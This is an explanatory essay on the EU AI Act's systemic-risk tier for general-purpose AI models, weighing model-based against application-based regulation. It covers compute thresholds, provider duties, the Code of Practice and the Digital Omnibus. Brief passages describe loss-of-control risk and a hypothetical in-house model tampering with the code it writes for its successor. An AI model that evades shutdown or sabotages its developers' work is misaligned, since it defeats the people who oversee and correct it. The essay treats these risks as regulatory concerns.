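# Systemic risk as a regulatory category for AI models, and the case for judging risk by application

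## What is in dispute: models, applications and two meanings of systemic risk

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, dates from 2024. It places extra duties on companies that make the most advanced general-purpose AI models, which it classes as posing "systemic risk". A general-purpose model can do many different tasks, such as drafting text, translating and writing software, and other companies can build it into their products. Under most of the Act, however, duties depend on what people use the software for. A tool that ranks job applicants carries heavy duties and a spam filter carries almost none, whatever technology they use.

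The extra tier had critics before it became law. Its defenders favour model-based regulation, in which rules apply to a model because of its properties, such as its abilities or the amount of computation used to train it. They argue that some abilities are dangerous enough to check before anyone has decided how to use the model. Advocates of application-based regulation reply that a model does nothing until someone uses it, so the law should focus on how it is used. Developer-based regulation would instead apply rules based on features of the company, such as its revenue or research spending. Some scholars accept that AI poses systemic risks but think the Act defines them wrongly.

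### From model to application

A model is a trained network. It consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and an architecture, which determines how those numbers combine to turn an input into an output. An AI system is one or more models plus the parts that make them usable, such as a chat window, filters or a connection to a database. An application is a particular use of a system in a particular setting. *Recital 97*, one of the explanatory notes at the front of the AI Act, makes the same distinction between model and system, stating that a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system.

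The distinction between AI models and AI systems is less settled than it looks. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) collected definitions from regulators, standards bodies and academic papers, and found 83 for AI systems and 43 for AI models. Article 3 of the AI Act likewise defines "AI system" and "general-purpose AI model", but not "AI model".

Training sets the model's parameters. The developer runs huge quantities of text or other data through the network and adjusts the parameters along the way. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, an early analysis of the law, gives a rough estimate by multiplying the speed of the computers by the number of seconds they ran. Ten thousand chips that each sustain 400 trillion operations a second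 would perform about 10²⁵ operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros) in thirty days. The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is among the most advanced.

Suppose a developer trains a language model and sells access to it over the internet. The developer chose the training data and the architecture, decided which requests the model should refuse, and can test the model before releasing it. A software firm then builds the model into a tool for screening job applicants. The firm writes the standing instructions, decides which parts of a CV the model sees and whether it returns a score or a summary, and declares what the tool is for. A city government buys the tool and decides which vacancies to use it for and whether an official reads the applications it ranks lowest. *A law for foundation models*, a 2023 essay on the OECD's AI policy site, describes a similar chain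 from OpenAI's GPT-4 down to the applicant, who controls none of it. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) calls the developer the model's provider, the software firm the integrator and the city the deployer, though a large technology company may be all three.

A customer-service chatbot can run on the same model. The integrator connects it to order records and a returns policy, and the shop that deploys it decides whether it may issue refunds and when a human takes over. For a coding agent, the integrator adds software that lets the model edit files and run commands, and the customer decides which machines and passwords it can access. The European Commission, the EU's executive, says such an agent is normally an AI system under the Act because it has some form of interface.

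The possible harms differ greatly: an unfair rejection, a false promise about a refund, or a wiped database. Since the parameters are the same in all three cases, the difference must come from what the integrator and the deployer did. This is the intuition behind regulating applications. But the example also supports regulating models. If the model acquired a prejudice from its training data or learned to write malicious code, that prejudice or ability is present in every product built on it. An integrator can try to filter it out but usually cannot inspect the training that produced it.

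Control shifts again if the developer publishes the weights. Anyone can then download the model, run it on their own machines and train it further (fine-tuning). The developer can no longer monitor how people use the model, withdraw it, or prevent them from training away its refusals. Teichmann reads the Act's lighter duties for openly released models as a response to this loss of control, since a law cannot sensibly require a company to supervise what it no longer controls. One could equally conclude that checks before release matter more for such models, because the developer cannot withdraw them later. Someone who changes a model enough through fine-tuning has made a new one and takes on a provider's duties, but Teichmann considers how much change is enough to be one of the Act's larger grey areas.

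Courts and regulators have already had to decide whether a model or its application was at fault. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case in which a court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chatbot app, of producing obscene material. The court blamed the app and cleared the underlying model because the app's own components had drawn the material out. In Italy, by contrast, the problem was with the model. The data protection authority banned ChatGPT in 2023 over the personal data in its training set, then let it return once OpenAI had added disclosures to the service. These changed the system, but any personal data the model had absorbed may well have stayed in it.

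### Systemic risk, from banks to AI models

The term "systemic risk" comes from the study of banking. Kaufman and Scott (2003), in *What Is Systemic Risk*, define it as the risk of "breakdowns in an entire system, as opposed to breakdowns in individual parts", and add that the sign of it is correlation, with most or all of the parts going down together. They find the term used in three ways. The first is a shock so large that it hits the whole economy at once. The second is a chain reaction, in which Bank A defaults on a debt to Bank B, the loss exceeds B's capital, B defaults on Bank C, and so on. The third is a common shock, in which one bank's failure makes investors look for other banks with similar holdings and pull their money out, even though the failed bank owed those banks nothing.

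Connections between the parts cause the damage in the chain reaction, and similarities between them cause it in the common shock, so size alone is weak evidence of systemic risk. When Continental Illinois, the seventh-largest bank in the United States, failed in 1984, nearly 2,300 other banks had deposits with it or had lent to it. The government protected all its creditors, so no bank lost money. Kaufman and Scott report that congressional staff later calculated what would have happened without that protection: even at a loss of sixty cents on the dollar, more than ten times the actual loss, only 27 banks would have become insolvent. To calculate this, the staff needed to know who was exposed to whom and how much capital each bank held. The Atlanta Fed's *Notes from the Vault* calls the definition probably the best one published but points out that "breakdown" is vague.

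*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) traces how the term "systemic risk" entered EU law. After the 2008 financial crisis, a regulation on financial supervision defined it as disruption of the financial system that could seriously harm the EU's market and the wider economy. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, then applied the term to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Act lists systemic risks, including illegal content and harm to elections, but does not define the term.

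The AI Act's own definition starts from what a model can do. Article 3 defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also have a significant effect on the EU market, through the models' reach or through harm to health, safety, security, rights or society, and must be able to spread at scale down the value chain to the businesses that build on the model. In its published answers on the law, the European Commission describes systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models, such as making chemical or biological weapons easier to develop, or losing control of a model that acts autonomously.

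A risk can fit one meaning of systemic risk without fitting the other. If a model gave one group the help it needed to make a chemical weapon, the harm could be terrible without any AI system having failed, let alone a chain of them. If thousands of employers screened applicants with tools built on the same mediocre, outdated model, and it marked down the same kind of person every time, those applicants would be shut out of all those jobs at once. That closely resembles the common shock of the banking literature, yet the risk is not specific to the most advanced models. Hacker and colleagues think the Act's definition goes against decades of work in finance and other fields, where researchers looked for systemic risk in how parts interact rather than in the properties of one part.

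### How models got a tier of their own

The Commission's original proposal of April 2021 contained none of this. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) describes how the proposal sorted uses of AI into four classes. The law would ban unacceptable uses, place most of the duties on high-risk uses, require some openness towards the public for limited-risk uses such as chatbots, and require nothing for minimal-risk uses. The Commission expected at most 5 to 15 percent of all AI applications to be high-risk.

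The scheme came from EU product-safety law, which begins with a product's intended purpose. A toaster's maker declares what it is for, and the checks follow from that. A general-purpose model has no such purpose, or has countless ones. Slovenia and France drew opposite conclusions from this when each chaired the Council, where national governments negotiate EU laws. Slovenia's text of November 2021, quoted in Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021), excluded general-purpose systems for that reason, unless someone combined them with a high-risk application. Six months later, France brought them back in if they might serve as high-risk systems. The Council's agreed position of December 2022 still tied the rules to high-risk uses, and a developer could avoid them by forbidding such uses in its terms.

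OpenAI had released ChatGPT six days earlier. The European Parliament took longer to reach its position, so it had time to react. In June 2023 it voted for duties on every developer of a foundation model, then the term for a large model that others adapt. Part of the motive was fairness between companies in the supply chain. *A law for foundation models* objected that the 2021 draft would have made a small European firm responsible for design choices in another company's model, which it could not examine, with fines of up to 4 percent of worldwide turnover.

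The same essay argued that the Parliament had overcorrected, because its rules would burden small developers as much as OpenAI. It proposed that the Commission use evidence such as money invested, training compute, capabilities and downloads to designate a short list of "systemic foundation models", much as it already designated very large platforms. The essay used "systemic" to label models that were both highly capable and important to the market, and did not explain how failures would spread.

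In October 2023 the Commission suggested two tiers in the negotiations, and the debate shifted to where the upper tier should begin. Google (2023) described two candidates for that tier, "very capable foundation models" and general-purpose systems "at scale". France, Germany and Italy rejected the upper tier altogether. Their joint paper of November, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), holds that the dangers "lie in the application of AI systems rather than in the technology itself". The three governments also wanted every developer of a foundation model to publish a model card describing the model's capabilities, limits and safety test results, with penalties possible later for repeated breaches. They therefore accepted some duties at the level of the model, but objected to untested binding rules and to singling out a top tier.

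Spain, which then held the Council presidency, kept both routes that Google had described. Its draft, in the Council of the EU's *Preparation for the trilogue* (2023), covered any model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train or was available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* reports that negotiators had considered compute thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁶. They settled on 10²⁵ on 8 December, at the end of a 36-hour session, and made the number of business users only one factor among several.

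### Three questions that run together

Much of the argument since then has mixed up three questions, and a person can answer each without being committed on the others.

One dispute is whether a model can be dangerous apart from any use. Taken literally, it cannot, because a file of numbers on a disk harms nobody. Defenders of model rules need a weaker claim, that some abilities are so harmful in the hands of a few people that checks on each application would come too late or would have nobody to check. The Act's definitions give this claim some support. Under Article 3, a person who uses an AI system for private, non-professional ends is not a "deployer", and someone misusing a downloaded model at home is unlikely to have declared an intended purpose.

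Whether "systemic" is the right name for that danger is a separate question, and it matters because the name affects what regulators look for. If the danger lies in what a model can do, regulators need tests of the model. If it lies in how many hospitals, banks and employers depend on the same model, they would learn little from such tests and would need something closer to the table of exposures that congressional staff drew up for Continental Illinois.

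Another dispute is whether a threshold can identify the dangerous models, whatever the danger is called. Google's paper accepted that new capabilities bring new risks, but still wanted voluntary codes to settle which models the rules should cover. Hacker and colleagues worry that a compute threshold could catch a large model that hardly anyone relies on and miss a small one deep inside critical infrastructure. Whether models are dangerous is a separate question from whether 10²⁵ operations is a good threshold. Models could be dangerous even if that number is a bad one, and evidence that a model can help design a pathogen would not show that counting operations is the way to find such models.

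## The European Union's systemic-risk tier

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. They bind a model's provider, the company that develops the model or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the current Act, shows that the rules apply wherever the provider is based, so American and Chinese developers come under them as soon as they offer a model in the EU.

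### The definitions

Under Article 3, a general-purpose model must display "significant generality". Models that a company uses only for research or prototyping before release fall outside the definition.

"Significant generality" is hard to measure, so the Commission published guidelines in July 2025 that add a compute threshold. According to its *General FAQ*, the criteria are more than 10²³ operations of training compute and the ability to generate language, or to turn text into images or video. The ten thousand chips in the earlier example, which needed a month to reach 10²⁵ operations, would reach 10²³ in about seven hours.

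The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the leading models, so the standard rises as those models improve. A model that was among the leaders in 2024 may be far behind by the end of 2026 without any change to its parameters.

A risk counts as systemic under the Act only if it meets three conditions. It must be specific to these high-impact capabilities, it must affect the EU market significantly, and it must be able to spread widely among the businesses that build on the model.

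Language models of every size sometimes invent court rulings, for example. That fault can spread through every legal product built on such a model, but it fails the first condition because it is not specific to the most advanced models. An ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in widely used software would meet the condition, as long as only the leading models had it. It is less clear whether the risk would still count as systemic once weaker models gained the same ability. On a strict reading it would not, even though more people could then cause the harm.

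### Two routes into the tier

Article 51 places a model in the systemic-risk tier if it has high-impact capabilities, as shown by suitable technical tools such as benchmarks, or if the Commission decides that it has "capabilities or an impact equivalent" to those. The Commission can decide this on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises on the Act.

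The threshold of 10²⁵ operations applies to the first route. The Act presumes that a model above it has high-impact capabilities, and it is up to the provider to argue otherwise. A model below the threshold can still enter the tier by either route.

The threshold is based on compute because, according to Recital 111, people may discover the full range of a model's capabilities only after its release, whereas a developer can count operations beforehand. The recital calls compute "one of the relevant approximations" for capability. The count adds up the operations used to improve the model before deployment, including pre-training (the main training run), synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. If a developer uses 8 × 10²⁴ operations for pre-training, 1.5 × 10²⁴ for synthetic data and 10²⁴ for fine-tuning, the total of 1.05 × 10²⁵ passes the threshold even though no single stage does.

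The Commission must update the threshold when necessary to keep up with the state of the art. It does so through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects, normally within three months. As of 27 July 2026, the threshold was still 10²⁵, though people disagree about whether that is a good level.

For the second route, Annex XIII lists seven criteria that the Commission must take into account:

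- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the training data;
- training compute, or substitutes for it such as the estimated cost, time or energy of training;
- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences;
- results on benchmarks and other evaluations, including the model's autonomy, its ability to learn new tasks and the tools it can use;
- impact on the EU market through reach, which the annex presumes to be high once the model is available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU;
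- the number of registered end-users.

The annex assigns no weights to these criteria. Its figure of 10,000 business users also has much less legal effect than the compute threshold. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations is in the tier unless its provider can show otherwise, while passing 10,000 business users meets only one of the criteria the Commission would use if it considered designating the model.

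The European Commission has indicated when it might use this power. Its *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) states that some less advanced models may pose systemic risks through their reach, scalability or scaffolding (the software around a model that lets it plan and use tools). In its answers on AI agents, the Commission adds that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive.

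The criteria on reach are hard to reconcile with the definition of systemic risk. Suppose the Commission designates a mediocre model because half of Europe's hospitals depend on it. The provider must then assess and mitigate systemic risks, which the Act defines as risks specific to capabilities that this model lacks. Recital 111 attributes systemic risks to particularly high capabilities but then treats reach as sufficient by itself. A court would probably try to give such a designation some effect, because the criteria on reach would otherwise be pointless, but the text gives little guidance on how to do so.

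### Notification and rebuttal

Under Article 52, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the high-impact condition, or of learning that it will. A company that has reserved enough computing time for 3 × 10²⁵ operations knows well before training ends that its model will cross the threshold, so the Commission should hear of most such models before their release. Article 52 does not make the provider wait for a reply, so this is not a licensing system.

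The provider can try to rebut the presumption by submitting arguments with its notification that the model, "exceptionally" and because of its specific characteristics, presents no systemic risks. The provider bears the burden of proof. If the arguments are not sufficiently substantiated, the Commission must reject them and the model stays in the tier. Because the standard moves, a provider could plausibly argue that its model performs well below the leading models even though it took 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train. Arguing that the model has good safeguards looks weaker, since the tier's duties already require safeguards.

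If a provider fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can designate the model once it finds out. A provider whose model was designated under Annex XIII can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new, objective and detailed reasons. If the Commission refuses, the provider can ask again six months later. Article 52 has no similar provision for a provider whose rebuttal failed. The Commission must also publish a list of the models in the tier and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets.

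### What providers owe

Article 53 sets the duties of every general-purpose provider. Article 55 adds the duties that apply only in the tier.

| Subject | Every general-purpose provider | Additional duties in the tier |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | Records of training, testing and evaluation results, for the authorities on request; information for companies that build on the model | No exemption for open-source models |
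| Training data | A copyright policy and a public summary of the training content | None |
| Evaluation | No set standard of testing | State-of-the-art evaluation, including documented adversarial testing |
| Risk | None | Assessment and mitigation of systemic risks at EU level |
| Incidents | None | Tracking, documenting and reporting serious incidents |
| Security | None | Adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure |

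Article 53 mostly concerns information. In principle, a provider could record that its model readily gives dangerous advice and still comply. Article 55 requires the provider to look for such problems and reduce them. Adversarial testing means deliberately trying to make the model misbehave, for instance by disguising a forbidden request. The security duty matters because anyone who steals the parameters can run the model without the developer's controls.

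Providers are exempt from both documentation duties in Article 53 if they release a model under a free and open-source licence and publish its parameters, architecture and information on its use. They still need a copyright policy and a summary of the training content. The exemption does not apply to models in the systemic-risk tier.

These duties apply to models, but they extend to how other people use those models, because Article 55 covers risks from a model's development, release or use. The Act also defines a serious incident as one in which an AI system, not a model, leads to harm such as a death, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights law. A model's developer may learn of such an incident only from the company running the system.

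### The Code of Practice

Article 55 does not specify which tests to run or how much risk is acceptable. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025, is more specific. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security, but only the last concerns the systemic-risk tier. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called that chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their most advanced models.

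Signing the Code is voluntary. Providers may rely on it to demonstrate compliance until a European harmonised standard exists, and those that do not sign must show the Commission another adequate means of compliance. A harmonised standard will carry more legal weight, because a company that follows one is presumed to comply with the duties the standard covers. The Code creates no such presumption, as stated in the preamble to Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI.

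A signatory begins with a safety and security framework, a document that sets out how it will manage systemic risks and keep them acceptable. According to the European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), it must always consider four specified risks:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** the model makes attacks or accidents with such materials easier to cause or more damaging.
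- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables sophisticated attacks on a large scale, including on critical systems.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model helps someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

The provider must also look for other risks, starting from the five kinds of harm in Article 3: to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It lists risks of these kinds that its model could pose and checks each against the three conditions in the legal definition. The chapter also lists features that count towards a risk being systemic but are not required. The risk may grow with the model's capability or reach, develop quickly, set off further harms, be hard to reverse, or allow a few people or events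 to cause very large damage. In the banking literature, one failure setting off others is a large part of what systemic risk means, but in the Code it is only a contributing feature.

This leaves the provider considerable discretion. The Commission's 2024 document gives harmful discrimination at scale as an example of a systemic risk, but it is not one of the four risks that every signatory must consider. A provider could drop it from the list by reasoning that weaker models discriminate too, so the risk is not specific to high-impact capabilities.

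The chapter applies to models, not AI systems, but signatories accept that they must consider the systems a model is likely to become part of. Otherwise they might test a model alone and miss what it can do with access to a web browser and a bank account. Providers must also bring in independent evaluators unless, according to the encyclopedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, they can show that the model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies or they cannot find a qualified evaluator. Similarity depends on benchmark results and on features such as architecture. Since companies seldom have such details about a rival's model, the similarity exception mainly helps developers releasing a model closely related to one of their own earlier models.

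In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the experts who led the drafting named OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus among the models then subject to the tier's duties. The Commission lists 21 signatories of the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Many of the others probably have no model in the tier, in which case the safety chapter places no duties on them. xAI, the developer of Grok, signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, and Euronews (2025) reported its complaint that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI". TechInformed found no Chinese companies on the first list. The Act still binds all of these companies for any model they place on the EU market.

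### One model and one hiring tool

In the earlier example, a software firm builds a hiring tool on a developer's model and sells it to a city government. Suppose the model took 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train. Once all the rules apply, the developer, the firm and the city each have their own duties.

The developer must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its systemic risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. It must also meet the general duties on documentation, copyright and training data. None of these duties clearly requires the developer to check whether the model marks down applicants with foreign-sounding names. The developer must give the software firm enough information for "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model, but the full technical documentation, including the evaluation results, goes only to the authorities.

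The software firm is the provider of a high-risk system because Annex III of the Act lists recruitment as a sensitive use. It would have the same duties if it had used a model a thousand times smaller. It needs a risk-management system, controls on data quality, automatic logs and a way for people to oversee the tool. It must also register the tool in an EU database and write instructions for the city. Before selling the tool, the firm must establish that the tool meets the requirements. The firm does this assessment itself, because biometric systems are the only Annex III uses that can involve an outside assessor.

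The city is the deployer. It has to follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the tool, keep its logs and tell applicants that it is using AI to help decide. As a public body, it must also assess the tool's effects on fundamental rights before using it.

The software firm is in the hardest position, since it answers for behaviour that may come from training it never saw. Article 25 requires the firm and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other assistance the firm needs. The 2024 text referred to suppliers of "tools, services, components, or processes". CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) read "components" as including models. The Digital Omnibus settled the point by naming AI models, and also made breaches punishable by fines. But the article does not specify how much access a supplier must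 give, and a small firm negotiating with one of the largest AI developers may get little. If the firm believes the developer has broken the rules for general-purpose models, it can use the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026).

The allocation of duties can change if the software firm fine-tunes the model, for example on past job applications. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that the Act does not settle who is then responsible for the changed model. The Commission's guidelines treat the firm as the provider of a new model if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, which here is about 6.7 × 10²⁴ operations, or nineteen days on the ten thousand chips described above. Hardly any maker of recruitment software will use that much compute, so in practice the developer keeps the duties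 for the model and the firm keeps the duties for the tool.

The city might instead skip the software firm, subscribe to the developer's general chatbot and ask it to rank the applicants. The city would then become the provider of a high-risk system, with all the duties the software firm had, because it changed the chatbot's intended purpose to a high-risk one. The developer would have to supply documentation, describe known failures and give access for testing, unless it had clearly specified that customers are not to turn the chatbot into a high-risk system. This exemption does not cover the written agreement that a company supplying only the model must make. The Council's draft of 2022 would have let developers avoid the rules in much the same way.

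If the developer also built and sold the hiring tool, it would have both sets of duties. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, would then oversee the tool as well as the model. A national authority would still supervise the city as the tool's deployer.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026. It did not change Articles 51 to 55, Annex XIII, or the definitions of general-purpose models, high-impact capabilities and systemic risk. It changed the rules on codes of practice only in their procedure. The Commission now publishes an assessment of whether a code is adequate and can no longer approve one through an implementing act, a binding decision on how to apply the law.

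The dates of the high-risk rules changed much more. The Omnibus postponed the rules for the uses in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, mainly because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists employment among the fields affected. Article 25 also moves to the later date, so the software firm cannot yet insist on the written agreement that the article requires. Tools already on the market by that date are exempt unless their design changes significantly. But because the hiring tool is for a public authority, the firm and the city would have to comply by 2 August 2030 even if its design stayed the same.

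In December 2026, the developer must already meet its duties, and since August the Commission has been able to fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover. If it had released the model before 2 August 2025, it would have until August 2027 to comply. The software firm and the city do not yet have to meet any of the high-risk duties described above, but they must still follow other laws on discrimination and data protection.

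The Omnibus also added a ban, in force since 2 December 2026, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. It covers systems made for that purpose and systems from which users can foreseeably and repeatedly obtain such images because the provider has not taken adequate precautions. The preamble says companies may still develop the underlying technical capabilities, so the ban applies to the system. Yet the precautions it suggests include cleaning the training data and teaching the model to refuse, which are changes to the model.

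## The case for regulating the model

Only a model's developer can take certain precautions against AI-generated sexual images, such as cleaning the original training data. Supporters of model-based regulation think the same is true of many other risks. They make five main arguments, each with its own assumptions and covering different risks, so a reader can accept one and reject the rest.

### Too many uses to list

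In testimony reproduced on openparliament.ca, Jérémie Harris, co-founder of the AI security company Gladstone AI, told the Canadian parliament that a tool like ChatGPT has too many uses to count. He said the same model can be used in health care, then in space exploration, then in software engineering, and that regulators who write separate rules for each use would be playing a "losing game of whac-a-mole".

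Harris limited his case for regulating the model to "the more extreme" risks. His example was a general-purpose model that can orient itself in the world and is highly aware of its context, where he thought the danger came from the model itself. For other risks he wanted rules on applications, and he called the two approaches "deeply complementary", so his testimony doesn't support replacing application rules with model rules.

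The argument assumes that application rules need a complete list of uses, which is only partly true. The AI Act's list of sensitive uses names whole fields, such as employment, so it can cover a new kind of hiring tool without an amendment. Laws against fraud and discrimination need no list. The argument is stronger where there is no declared use to regulate, as when a model acts outside the task someone gave it or a person misuses one at home.

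The case for regulating the model also assumes that rules for models go out of date more slowly than rules for applications. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, compares political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's talking tree, who needs a whole day to say hello to another tree. But the same slow institutions write the rules for models. EU negotiators chose a threshold of 10²⁵ training operations in 2023, and leading models now take about 10²⁷, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. Rules for models do cover uses that nobody foresaw. A test for whether a model can write malicious code is informative about every product built on it, provided the regulator thought to ask for that test.

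### Flaws that pass into every product

In April 2023, while EU lawmakers were still revising the AI Act, researchers including Timnit Gebru of the Distributed AI Research Institute and Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute published a policy brief against exempting general-purpose AI. More than 50 people and organisations signed it. The researchers argued that such models carry inherent risks into many products and that companies cannot deal with these risks effectively "at the application layer" (Hendrix, 2023, *Experts Urge EU to Regard General Purpose AI as Serious Risk*).

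Mehtab Khan, one of the brief's contributors, gave the example of a model that imitates musicians without paying them. A regulator would want to know where the developer got its recordings and on what licence terms, but a firm that only sells an app built on the model may not know. Sarah Myers West, another contributor, accepted that putting all the responsibility on such firms could give the companies involved a kind of plausible deniability. The signatories also opposed letting developers escape responsibility with a standard disclaimer, as the Council's 2022 draft would have allowed.

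The argument depends on how little the downstream firm can detect and fix. In the hiring example, the software firm can submit the same CV under different names, compare the scores, and hide the names from the model if the scores differ. But it cannot find out what in the training data caused the problem, and the model may still infer a person's background from a school or an address. Other firms using the model would also have to find and patch the same flaw. Downstream firms can therefore do something about the flaw, but it would usually be cheaper and more thorough for the developer to fix it once.

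This argument covers everyday harms such as discrimination, invented facts and misuse of copyrighted work. Many of these fall outside the EU's systemic-risk tier because weaker models cause them too. The signatories wanted a broad category that even included facial-recognition services such as Amazon's Rekognition. Hendrix also reports that they worried narrow evaluation methods would become a "superficial checkbox exercise". Their case supports duties on all developers of general-purpose models much better than it supports an extra tier for the largest models.

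### Danger before release

Suppose a developer finishes training a model and spends three months using it to write code for the next one. The first model has no customers yet, and no other company has built anything on it. If a thief copies its parameters during those months, or the model tampers with the code it is writing, rules for products on the market would not yet have applied.

Developers rely heavily on AI in their own work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship on average eight times as much code per quarter as they did in 2021–2025. It warns that full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, might increase the risk of humans losing control of them. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop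 ways of slowing automated AI research. The signatories feared that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems.

Some of the most capable models also stay inside the companies that build them, so a law that applied only once a model reached customers would not cover them. Scientific American reports that Anthropic declined to release its Mythos model to the public because, the company said, it was too good at finding flaws in software. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes how unreleased Claude models found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards. The attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, but it alarmed cryptographers enough that they set up an emergency review group.

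This argument depends on internal use being seriously dangerous, and much of the evidence for that comes from the developers. Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, accused them of jumping on a "hype train" about self-improvement, according to Scientific American. A legal reply is that internal use is still a use, so a legislature could add "developing AI models" to its list of sensitive applications, and the duties would fall on the same companies.

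The risks before a model's release are loss of control, theft of the parameters and misuse by insiders. They don't justify making developers check for hiring bias, because no employer has used an unreleased model to reject an applicant. The AI Act only partly covers the period before release. It has an exception for research models, so a company that kept its best model for internal research could argue that the systemic-risk tier never applied to it.

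### Few developers, many deployers

The 2023 signatories objected to placing sole responsibility on downstream companies that "lack the resources, access, and ability" to deal with every risk. They noted that the original developers are often large and rich. Regulators also have an interest in dealing with a few developers, since one popular model can have more than 10,000 business users in the EU.

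Suppose a thorough test of whether a model can help design a biological weapon costs €2 million. The developer could run it once, but if 10,000 business users each had to run it, they would spend €20 billion, mostly on repeating the same work. Few of them would have biologists to run the test, and probably nobody wants thousands of companies practising how to extract information about biological weapons from a model.

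Testing a model once for all its customers saves work only if the result is the same for each of them. Giving this duty to the developer therefore makes sense for rare, specialised tests of ability, such as whether a model can explain how to make a pathogen more infectious, because the result depends little on who bought the model. It makes much less sense for harms that depend on local decisions, such as whether a shop lets its chatbot issue refunds without asking a person.

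The number of developers the rule covers also matters. The ten thousand chips in the earlier example need thirty days to reach 10²⁵ operations but more than eight years to reach 10²⁷. Only companies with enormous data centres can train at the higher figure in a reasonable time. Many more firms can reach the lower one, and doing so will become cheaper as chips improve. If the threshold stays fixed, it will therefore become gradually harder to claim that the duties fall on only a few rich companies.

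### Weights that nobody can recall

If the city in the hiring example discovers that its tool is unfair, it can stop using the tool. When mistakes are that easy to undo, a regulator can wait to see what goes wrong. But a developer cannot take back a model's weights once they are published, so the model has to be checked before release.

Developers could, as a precaution, release a model in stages. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) describes one version, in which the developer first offers the model to a few users through its own servers, lets in more as monitoring makes it more confident, and only then publishes the weights. The developer could withdraw the model at any point before publishing the weights.

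The case for regulating a model before its release assumes that tests can reveal what people will later get the model to do, including after further training. Holding back a model also achieves little if an equally capable one is already available to download. A law in one country cannot retrieve weights that a company has published in another.

The argument is strongest for deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks and weapons. It is weaker for bias, which publishing the weights may even help reduce, since a software firm with its own copy can retrain the model. The argument also doesn't favour rules for only the biggest models. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models that people can download and customise until few safeguards remain. Such a model could be well below the EU threshold. If permanence is the problem, the natural trigger for a check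 is the decision to publish, combined with tests of what the model can do.

### Which safeguards experts favour

In 2024, Uuk and colleagues surveyed 76 experts on which safeguards they thought would work. The researchers collected possible measures from academic papers, company documents and government reports. At a conference in California, 15 attendees rated an early list of 37 measures, and a workshop there helped the team refine the list to 27. The surveyed experts then rated how strongly they agreed that each measure, if developers of large general-purpose models adopted it, would effectively reduce four risks that the AI Act mentions: disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, and harmful bias. They could also mark a measure as technically infeasible, give their reasons, and choose a preferred combination of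 up to ten measures.

Eight measures stood out for both agreement and how often experts chose them:

| Measure | Share agreeing it would work, from the lowest to the highest of the four risks |
|---|---|
| Reporting incidents and sharing security information | 70–91% |
| Risk assessment before release | 70–86% |
| Independent audit of the model before release | 62–87% |
| Independent review of the developer's testing | 63–83% |
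| Protection for whistleblowers | 66–75% |
| Risk committees and similar internal controls | 59–79% |
| Limits, set by a third party, that halt development or release | 51–78% |
| Filtering of inputs and outputs | 51–84% |

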